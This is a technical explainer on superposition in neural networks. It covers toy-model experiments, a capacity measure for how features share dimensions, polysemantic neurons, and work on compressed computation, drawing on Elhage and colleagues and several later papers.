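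As the extra feature becomes more important, the model first drops it, then represents it in a shared dimension, and finally gives it a dimension of its own. In the last column, it has its own dimension only because the other two features share one, so a layer can have a dedicated direction for one feature and still have superposition.

Elhage and colleagues left the 120-degree arrangement out of their theoretical diagram, although in this calculation it is the best one when the three features are equally important. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that theoretical diagrams compare only selected solutions, while empirical ones show the solutions reached in training. Neither kind proves that a solution is the best possible.

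### What a narrower layer does

Every entry in that table is for a layer of width 2 with the same sparsity. A layer this narrow can't give each of the three features its own dimension. Whether it represents features in shared dimensions or drops some of them depends on how sparse and how important the features are, and on whether the decoder has a nonlinearity that can remove interference.

Superposition also depends on the training objective. Elhage and colleagues report that they could easily eliminate it in their toy models by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in the middle layer. The layer stays the same width, but it now drops features below some level of importance, and the loss is higher.

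A layer can also drop some features while the others share dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained the same kind of model with 32 features, a width of 8 and p = 0.05, making each feature 10% less important than the one before. The layer dropped the ten least important features completely and represented the other 22, almost three per dimension.

A narrow layer can drop some features even when all of them are equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found this in *Emergent phases of superposition*, using 10,000 features that were equally important and equally sparse, with 50 active at a time on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of similar, substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length. As the layers became wider, the first group grew until it included every feature.

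Width therefore affects the choice somewhat. For a given number of active features, nearly perpendicular directions interfere more in a narrower layer. Below a certain width, the interference from representing every feature would outweigh the benefit, so the best solution drops some, even though they are no different from the rest. At every width tested, the layer represented more features than it had dimensions, so it was always in superposition. But the number of features per dimension was highest near the point where the layer could just represent them all. Narrower layers dropped more features and packed the remaining ones less tightly.

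### Replications and "confused" features

Elhage and colleagues published their paper with comments from outside researchers, including people at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI. Several had repeated the main experiments with their own code. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so the exact borders are specific to the ReLU.

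Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. He found a solution missing from the original diagrams. When features are dense and both are important, the best weights can be nearly identical, at about 0.71 each. Both outputs are then roughly the average of the two features, so the layer does not distinguish between them. McGrath called these "confused" features.

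The reason seems to be the missing bias. For two equally important features whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging them gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, the network has to output zero for a dropped feature, so dropping one gives a loss of p/3, which is always worse. Giving the features opposite directions of length 1 produces a loss of p²/3, which is better than averaging only when p is below about 0.57. With a bias, the network can output the dropped feature's mean value, which reduces the loss from dropping to p/3 − p²/4. Averaging is then no better than dropping, and it is worse if the features differ in importance.

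The confused solution shows that plots of feature lengths and overlaps can mislead. Both features have overlapping directions of substantial length, so such a plot would show them sharing a dimension. But when the features are dense enough for this solution to appear, a decoder can recover only about half of each feature's variance. The solution is therefore not superposition by the stricter definition, which also requires the values to be recoverable.

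McGrath also found settings in which the loss has two separate minima. Near a border, the lower minimum can be harder for training to reach. Depending on its starting weights, a network may therefore drop a feature when sharing would give a lower loss, or share when dropping the feature would.

### What the toy leaves out

The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a superposed code, which the mathematical arguments alone could not establish. But Elhage and colleagues chose to use more features than dimensions and to make the features sparse. Because the network's only task is to rebuild its input, the loss also rewards it for keeping every feature, at least a little. A language model, by contrast, benefits from a feature only if later layers can use it to predict text, and nobody knows how many such features there are or how often each is active.

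The middle layer also does no computation of its own, so Elhage and colleagues trained a separate model that has to calculate the absolute value of each input. Another simplification is that the basic model's features are independent, whereas features in real data can occur together, as dogs and leashes tend to do in photographs.

Even the need for a ReLU may be partly due to the set-up. *Alternative Models of Superposition* disputes the claim that superposition always depends on a nonlinearity applied to each output separately, and presents toy models designed as counterexamples. The calculation for the linear model still holds under its assumptions of squared error and uncorrelated features, but the result might not carry over to a network trained on a different objective.

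Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons that they saw in related toy models. They were much less sure about the neat geometric arrangements, which they thought might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

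## How features divide a limited number of dimensions

In the toy models, some features had a dimension to themselves, others shared one, and the layer dropped the rest. The fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself can describe all three outcomes. Elhage and colleagues call this fraction the feature's dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity and treat it as a limited quantity that training divides among the features.

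### Calculating capacity

The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / the sum over every feature j, including i itself, of (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The numerator is the squared overlap of the feature's direction with itself. The denominator is the same term plus the direction's squared overlaps with all the other directions. If wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, those extra terms are zero and the capacity is 1. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. For a dropped feature, whose direction has length zero, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

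Elhage and colleagues write the formula differently, but Shi and colleagues show that the two versions are equal.

For two opposite directions of length 1, the dot product is −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, with three directions at 120 degrees, each direction has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two, so each capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In the pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two. The squares of these four dot products add up to 1.5, so each capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5.

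| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 3 |

The triangle and the pentagon both use exactly two dimensions. So does a layer of width 2 that gives two features an axis each and drops three others (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2), or one that holds two opposite pairs and drops one feature (½ + ½ + ½ + ½ + 0 = 2). Because the total is the same in each case, we have to look at the individual capacities to tell whether a layer is sharing dimensions or dropping features.

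Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, feature i's capacity Cᵢ is also the fraction of its variance that we can explain by projecting the activations onto its direction. This is why the capacity of 1/2 for each feature in the opposite pair equals the R² of 0.5 that the best linear decoder reaches for two features on one neuron.

### Why the total cannot exceed the width

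Elhage and colleagues noticed in their experiments that the features' capacities add up to the layer's width when the features are packed efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed the width.

The proof uses the n-by-n table of dot products between feature directions. Each row has n numbers, so we can treat it as a vector in a space with one axis per feature. If we scale each row to length 1, the square of row i's entry on axis i equals Cᵢ.

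The feature directions span at most m dimensions, and so do the rows. Let V be the space that the rows span. Row i now has length 1 and lies in V, so its entry on axis i is at most the length of the perpendicular projection onto V of the unit vector along that axis. Cᵢ is therefore at most the square of that length.

V has a basis of at most m perpendicular vectors of length 1. The squared length of axis i's shadow is the sum of the squares of these vectors' ith entries. Adding up these squared lengths over all n axes counts every squared entry of every vector once. Each vector has length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1, and the total is at most m.

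A layer can also use less than its full capacity. The directions for "French" and "legal text" have a dot product of 0.6, so each feature has a capacity of 1/1.36, or about 0.74. The total is 1.47 in a layer of width 2, even though a suitable linear readout recovers both features. Scherlis and colleagues also offer a definition based in effect on the best linear readout instead of projection. It gives each feature a capacity of 1. The two definitions agree whenever the capacities under the first definition add up to the full width.

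### Three features in a plane

Shi and colleagues use the triangle to show how a fractional dimension affects recovery. The three features have directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and their values are never negative. They use the toy model's decoder without the bias.

If one feature is active at strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU removes the negative readings, so recovery is exact at any strength. If two features are active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the decoder outputs both active features at half strength. If all three are active at the same strength, their directions cancel and the layer holds zero, just as it does when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these inputs apart. The error grows without limit as that strength rises.

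The errors with two active features come from the ReLU decoder. We could instead subtract the lowest of the three readings from each reading and divide by 1.5, which turns 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 1 and 0. This recovers every input with at most two active features. If each feature is active independently with p = 0.1, the ReLU decoder makes errors on 2.8% of inputs and the improved decoder on 0.1%. Each feature's capacity is 2/3 with either decoder.

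A layer with two dimensions and three features always loses some combination of feature values. If it drops the third feature, it loses (0, 0, 1). If it stores the second and third as an opposite pair, it loses (0, 1, 1). If it arranges all three in a triangle, it loses (1, 1, 1). Elhage and colleagues note that when the features are equally important and equally sparse, (1, 1, 1) is the best combination to lose, because all three features are rarely active together.

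### Plateaus and polytopes

To see which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU toy model with 400 features and a width of 30. The features in each model were independent, equally important and equally sparse, and only the sparsity differed between models. For each model, they divided the width by the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A represented feature's direction has a length of about 1, so the result is roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature.

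As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, although the researchers had expected it to fall steadily. At 1/2, the represented features formed opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension. The layer represented about 60 of the 400 features this way and dropped the rest. Adding more features made little difference once they greatly outnumbered the dimensions, but doubling the layer's width doubled the number of features it represented.

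When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of each feature separately, the points clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. The nonzero values correspond to the five shapes in the table. They also expected a cluster at 1, for features with their own dimension. It was missing because, when features are dense and equally important, representing them individually works no better for the model than representing arbitrary mixtures of them.

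Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel each other would settle on a sphere. Minimizing the toy model's loss becomes a similar problem if only one feature is active at a time, every represented feature has length 1, and the biases are zero. The task is then to place a fixed number of points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

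Oddly, the features formed one-, two- and three-dimensional shapes even though the layer had 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the layer divides into small subspaces at right angles to each other, with one shape in each. They saw a sign of this with five features in three dimensions, where the Thomson solution is a triangle with one point above it and one below. Three features had a capacity of 2/3 and two had 1/2, as expected for a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the remaining axis, whereas equal shares would have given each feature 3/5. Features in different subspaces cannot interfere with each other, which may be why the model tends to learn this structure.

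The shapes also change when the features differ. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features in a plane, which form a regular pentagon when p = 0.05. When they made one feature active more often, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the model abruptly stopped representing it and arranged the other four features as two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also distort the shapes.

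*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses polygons in the two-dimensional model and proves that if a polygon of k features is a critical point of the loss when there are only k features, it remains one when there are more and the layer drops the extras. The slope of the loss is zero at a critical point, so training can linger near an arrangement that drops features even if a better one exists. This may help explain why Elhage and colleagues saw features jump between capacities during training, with a sudden drop in the loss each time.

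Elhage and colleagues held this detailed classification of shapes tentatively, writing that the structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true".

### Which features get the capacity

When features differ in importance, the layer also has to divide its capacity unequally. Scherlis and colleagues analysed this as an allocation problem. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise moving a little capacity from one to another would reduce the loss.

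Features with a capacity of 0 or 1 are exceptions. A very important feature may still have a higher marginal benefit than the others when its capacity reaches 1, but it cannot receive more. An unimportant feature may have a lower marginal benefit than the others even at zero capacity, so the layer does not represent it. This reasoning assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss. It also requires that feature directions exist for every allocation that fits the budget, which Scherlis and colleagues proved.

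Spreading capacity over several features, so that they share dimensions, makes sense when the marginal benefit of capacity falls as a feature gains more of it. If the marginal benefit rises instead, it is better to give some features a full dimension and the others nothing.

To calculate exact allocations, they used a model that computes a single number instead of rebuilding its input. The correct answer is

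y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, fewer than n. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the total plus a bias. The features are independent and all follow the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error, with the best bias, is

(k − 1) × the sum over i of (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)², plus 2 × the sum over all i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

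The first part is the error in the weight given to each feature. The second is interference, which occurs because squaring a sum of features produces products such as x₁x₂ that are not in the correct answer.

Here k is the features' kurtosis, which in this case is the average of xᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. Sparsity raises k. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly over a range centered on zero, k is 1.8/p. A higher k gives more weight to the first part of the loss, so interference becomes relatively less important.

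With the best choice of lengths, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is

2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

If k is above 3, this falls as Cᵢ rises, so sharing can be worthwhile. If k is 3 or less, it never falls, and the best solution gives the m most important features one dimension each and drops the rest. For the evenly spread values, sharing therefore requires p to be below 0.6.

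When k is above 3, the best allocation is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

with any negative result replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. Features with an importance of at least λ get a full dimension, and those with an importance of 2λ/(k − 1) or less get nothing. The ones in between share.

Reducing the total capacity raises λ. The table shows the effect on five features with importances of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 when k = 5 (p = 0.36 for the evenly spread values).

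| Width | λ | Importance 6 | Importance 4 | Importance 3 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the layer narrows, a feature can go from having its own dimension to sharing one, and then to having none. The feature with importance 3 goes through all three stages between widths 4 and 1. At width 4, the best solution gives four of the five features their own dimensions and drops the fifth, even though the features are sparse enough to share. The fifth feature isn't important enough to justify the interference it would cause.

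The threshold of 3 applies to this model, which has squared neurons and independent features centred on zero. It does not carry over directly to the ReLU toy model, because features there are never negative. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions of their model with ReLU and GELU (a smoother alternative to ReLU). They found the same general pattern, with allocations jumping between 0 and 1 when kurtosis was low and changing more gradually when it was high.

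They also compared their results with the model from Elhage and colleagues, in which capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large range of importance and sparsity. With six features and a width of 3, a feature in that model sometimes shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which never happened in the squared model. The general rule about marginal benefits may still hold in both, but the borders between full, shared and dropped features depend on the model.

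### Blocks and the spectral account

Scherlis and colleagues explain much of this difference with a theorem about layers that use all their capacity. In such a layer, the represented features fall into groups called blocks, and features in different blocks have perpendicular directions. Within each block, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction, and the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the block spans.

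The ReLU toy model tends to form many small blocks, such as pairs and triangles. The squared model puts all its shared features into one large block, which allows capacity to vary smoothly between features but ties their lengths to their capacities. We can choose axes that each mix only a few features when the blocks are small, but every axis may mix many features in a large block.

The theorem is useful only if trained layers use nearly all their capacity. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Spectral Superposition* by training the ReLU toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features. They trained it twice for each combination of 32 widths, from 16 to 512, and 50 levels of sparsity, from features that are always active to features active on 1% of inputs. Across the runs, the capacities added up to almost the full width, with a slight shortfall when the features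 were very sparse.

The analysis uses a matrix called the frame operator, F = WWᵀ. Multiplying a vector by F gives the sum of all the feature directions, each weighted by the vector's projection onto it. Each eigenvalue of F corresponds to a part of the space, and a larger eigenvalue means that features are more crowded there.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" are opposite directions on the third axis. F has an eigenvalue of 1.5 in the plane, where three features share two dimensions, and 2 on the axis, where two features share one. A feature's capacity is its squared length divided by its eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for each feature in the plane and 1/2 for each feature on the axis.

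A direction that spreads across regions with different eigenvalues wastes capacity. Suppose a direction of length 1 lies halfway between an axis with eigenvalue 1 and another with eigenvalue 3. Its capacity is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue, or 1/2, but it could contribute at most the average of 1/1 and 1/3, or 2/3, to the budget. If the capacities add up to exactly m, every feature's capacity must equal its maximum contribution, so every direction must lie in a region with a single eigenvalue.

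The features in each region therefore form a tight frame, a set of directions that covers all the dimensions of its subspace evenly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* explains that tight frames are convenient because they give simple formulas for reconstructing a vector from its projections. The triangle, the pentagon and the other shapes in the first table are tight frames.

This is close to the earlier theorem about blocks, but the spectral account's measurements apply to any weight matrix. They do not depend on the order of the features or the choice of axes, and they show how far each feature spreads across different regions. The account also covers layers that fall slightly short of full capacity. For example, if a layer uses 99% of its budget, features at least 10% short of their own maximum can account for no more than a tenth of the budget.

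A group that forms a tight frame can sometimes have more than one shape. For example, four directions in a plane can form two perpendicular pairs, and every feature has a capacity of 1/2 whatever the angle between the pairs. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use further symmetry tests to identify particular shapes. They verified only in toy models that capacity is almost fully used, so the complete classification doesn't yet extend to trained language models.

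### What capacity leaves out

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called capacity. The one defined here describes the geometry of the feature directions. It does not determine how accurately a decoder can recover the features, partly because the formula squares the overlaps and so ignores their signs. For example, two features on one neuron have a capacity of 1/2 each whether their directions are +1 and −1 or both +1. A ReLU decoder can recover sparse features well from opposite directions, but no decoder can tell which feature is active when the directions are identical.

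Capacity doesn't depend on sparsity either. A pentagon gives each feature 2/5 of a dimension whether the features are active on 1% of inputs or all of them, although recovery is much worse when they are always active.

Capacity also differs from information measured in bits. Suppose three features are each either on or off, and when on they add 4, 2 and 1 to a single neuron. The neuron then holds a whole number from 0 to 7, and each number corresponds to exactly one combination of features. A decoder with a lookup table can recover all three features perfectly, so the neuron carries up to three bits. But the features' capacities are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, which add up to only 1.

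With unlimited precision, one neuron could hold any number of on-off features in this way. Shi and colleagues give a limit for finite precision. If each neuron's value lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish values only when they are at least δ apart, a layer of m neurons can hold at most m × log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. For R = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 7.7 bits per neuron. This limit depends on precision, which the formula for capacity does not include.

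A feature's capacity does not show whether the network uses that feature. We calculate capacity only from the directions in which features enter a layer, so a feature can have a full dimension there even if no later layer uses it. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value inside the layer and measure the effect on the output.

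## Polysemantic neurons and distributed codes in layers that compute

In the basic toy model, rotating the middle layer changes the weights but not the outputs, so a polysemantic neuron there may just reflect an arbitrary choice of axes.

A ReLU on each hidden neuron removes this freedom. We can then meaningfully ask what a particular neuron responds to, and read the answer from its weights.

Elhage and colleagues first added this ReLU to the model that only stores features. They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, the layer lost its single-feature neurons and represented more features overall.

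| p (approximate) | Neurons with one feature | The other neurons | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons | 10 |

When two neurons hold three features, they use a kind of binary code, with directions along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, one feature activates both neurons and the others activate one neuron each. At the sparsest settings, each of the ten features has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron responds to four features. This code works well when one feature is active at a time. But if the features on neurons 1–2 and 3–4 are equally active, they activate the same four neurons as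 the features on 1–3 and 2–4 would. At p = 0.04, two or more of the ten features are active on about 6% of inputs.

A weakness of this model is that it can copy its input without a ReLU in the hidden layer. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Without biases but with enough features, the network simulated a bias by averaging over many features. The researchers therefore looked for a task that requires the ReLU.

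### Computing absolute values

They chose the absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. Each feature in this experiment is active with probability p, and its value is then spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network has to output the absolute value of every feature. It uses separate weights to read the features and to write the outputs:

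h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The loss is again the squared error weighted by importance.

With three features and six neurons, each feature gets one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the output adds the two. Each feature is spread over two neurons, but all six neurons are monosemantic, so a distributed code doesn't have to involve polysemantic neurons.

### From monosemantic to polysemantic neurons

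Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before, so an error on the twenty-first counted about 1% as much as the same error on the first, and an error on the last counted for almost nothing.

At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron represented a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At p = 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. More neurons were polysemantic at p = 0.01, and they were even more polysemantic at p = 0.003. At p = 0.001, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic.

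The change comes from how often features that share a neuron are active at the same time, not from the width, which was 40 throughout. If a neuron represents five features and one of them is active, the chance that at least one of the other four is also active is 76% at p = 0.3, 4% at p = 0.01 and 0.4% at p = 0.001. Unimportant features can share neurons at lower sparsity because errors in them add little to the loss.

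Many neurons in the partly shared layers had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Their strongest activations would almost always come from the main feature, while weaker ones would come from a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had seen a similar pattern in language models, though they called the resemblance only suggestive.

Elhage and colleagues judged how polysemantic each neuron was only by eye, from plots of the weights. They also point out that losses at different levels of sparsity are not comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task. The results therefore show that the network shares neurons among features, but not how much sharing improves its performance.

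### How one neuron cancels another's output

To see how the sharing works, Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of one network in which only a few neurons served several features. Suppose a neuron has to handle positive values of feature a and negative values of feature b. The obvious choice is incoming weights of 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 1 to each output, but then a = 1 alone also produces an output of 1 for b, and b = −1 alone also produces an output of 1 for a.

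The trained network used unequal weights instead. In their example, the neuron computes

ReLU(2a − ½b),

and its outgoing weights are ½ to output a and 2 to output b. If b = −1 and a is inactive, the neuron's value is ½. Output b then receives the correct 1, and output a receives an unwanted ¼. If a = 1 and b is inactive, the neuron's value is 2. Output a receives the correct 1, but output b receives an unwanted 4. The unequal weights have moved most of the interference onto b.

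A second neuron can remove the unwanted signal at output b. Suppose this neuron responds to positive values of a and has an outgoing weight of −5 to output b. When a = 1 alone, output b receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. When b = −1 alone, the second neuron is inactive, so the correct output is unchanged.

This works only when a and b are not both active. If a = 1 and b = −1, the first neuron's value is 2.5, so output b receives 5 − 5 = 0 when it should receive 1. If the features are independent and p = 0.01, both are active on one input in 10,000.

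Elhage and colleagues found two such pairs of neurons in the network. This pattern did not explain a few other weights, which they believed acted as small conditional biases. As Shi and colleagues point out, the tracing establishes the mechanism only in this toy network.

### Changing the number of neurons

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, varied the width of the layer of neurons. The network had 100 on-off inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and had to compute for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs whether both were on. This is the Universal-AND problem, which Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The inputs fed into a layer of ReLU neurons, and a linear readout computed all 4,950 answers from that layer's output. The readout had separate weights for each answer, so only the number of neurons was limited.

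With three inputs on, only three pairs have both inputs on, while 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither. A network could therefore get a low unweighted squared error by outputting "no" for every pair. Newgas prevented this by weighting the error so that the three cases counted equally.

The trained networks had a simple solution. Each neuron's incoming weights took one of two values, typically around 0.1 or −0.25, assigned to inputs in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, these two values divide the neurons into four groups. The table shows each group's activation with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the third active input.

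| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the two outer columns, subtract the two middle ones and multiply by 4, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the correct answer in every row. Other active inputs disturb these values, but the readout reduces the disturbance by averaging over many neurons. Every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers.

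Newgas usually used 1,000 neurons but found the same design at almost all widths, with more noise in narrower layers. By Newgas's approximate analysis, the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so halving the width doubles the variance. In this task, a narrower layer still answered every pair, but less accurately.

Widening the layer to 4,950 neurons didn't end the sharing either. The network could then have given each pair its own neuron and made no errors, but training still produced the shared code, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the sharing at that width.

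The shared code needed sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, training tended towards cruder solutions, particularly in layers with 100 neurons or fewer. Some networks added the two inputs and multiplied by 0.4. Others left the incoming weights at their random starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

A simpler task makes it easier to tell whether a network shares neurons among features or drops some features. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 equally important features. They needed a network that performed more computations than it had neurons so they could test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

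In their network, a fixed random matrix first writes the features into a stream of 1,000 numbers. The 50 neurons read from the stream and add their results to it. The transpose of the same matrix then reads off the outputs. The target for each feature is x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x, so the neurons apparently need to add only ReLU(x).

A single neuron can compute this exactly for one feature, so the simplest solution serves 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, with a value spread evenly between −1 and 1, its average squared error is

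½ × ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6.

Averaged over all 100 features, that error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, and several neurons contributed to each feature. It appeared to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. They said they made the stream 1,000 numbers wide because the trained network beat the simple solution in that setting.

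### The hidden mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. Its directions overlap slightly, so reading a feature from the stream also picks up a little of every other feature, typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, of its value. If M is the table of these errors with their signs reversed, the stream on its own produces x − Mx instead of x. To reach the target of x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to supply

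ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term is a linear mixture of the features that was unintentionally included in the task. Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the model as a single layer of neurons trained directly on this target, so they could change only M. The network beat the simple solution on sparse inputs when M was of the original kind or a random one of similar size, but not when M was zero.

The mixing might still have only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. To check, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets. Its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution.

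They also varied the typical size of the entries in M from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until about 0.03 and then rose. The neurons read and wrote mostly in a 50-dimensional part of the space, along the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. This may be because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 has a linear part, x/2, which adding Mx enlarges in some directions and shrinks in others. A network that can handle only 50 directions would then get a lower loss by ignoring the directions in which the linear part shrinks. Bhagat and colleagues don't claim to have worked out the full mechanism. Weights they constructed from M alone also beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network.

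The neurons in this network were polysemantic, and each feature used several of them. Even so, the network had no advantage in computing the 100 ReLUs themselves. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, but the return to the simple solution on clean targets is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

### Squared errors and fourth powers

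Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, and a colleague then found a version of the network that does seem to share its neurons among features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the mixing term and trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLUs of 100 features, with p = 0.02. The network again computed the ReLUs of only half the features when trained to minimise squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained to minimise the average fourth power of the error.

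The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean measures how evenly the errors are distributed. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error. For powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts.

A rough calculation shows why the power matters. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1 and its own output is c, so it has an error of 1 − c. The signal also leaks into the other 99 outputs. Fifty neurons followed by a linear readout can't keep 100 features apart, and the lower bound on total overlap, n(n − m)/m, applies to these leaks too. For 100 features and a width of 50, the squared leaks add up to at least c² per feature on average, which means 99 leaks of about 0.1c each if they are equal. The total squared error is then at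 least

(1 − c)² + c²,

which is never less than ½. Dropping half the features also gives an average of ½, because a served feature has an error of 0 and a dropped one an error of 1. So under squared error, sharing can at best equal dropping, just as it did for linear readouts in the storage model.

Fourth powers make the small leaks almost irrelevant. The total becomes

(1 − c)⁴ + c⁴/99,

which has a minimum of about 0.006, compared with an average of ½ for dropping half the features. The minimum is at c = 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network did reduce its outputs like this, to about 0.81 times the correct value, and they give the same reason, that weaker outputs leak less. The close agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes equal leaks and a single active feature.

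### Testing the shared code

The trained weights form a simple code. Each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and small negative weights, averaging −0.02, to the rest. Each neuron has large positive weights from between 10 and 12 features. When a feature is active with a positive value, the neurons to which it has large positive weights fire, and the ReLU sets the others to zero. Two features share only about half a neuron on average, so many pairs share none.

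Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by moving the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature with the same number of neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. The output therefore depends much more on which neurons are active than on their exact activation strengths.

They then replaced the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse of the incoming weights, which is essentially the closest available thing to an inverse. The loss rose to only 1.15 times that of the trained network.

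The most demanding test rebuilt the network by keeping the list of which neurons each feature uses but replacing all the weights with three numbers, which set the size of the large incoming weights, the size of the small ones and the scale of the calculated readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Serving half the features and dropping the rest gave a loss 28 times the trained network's.

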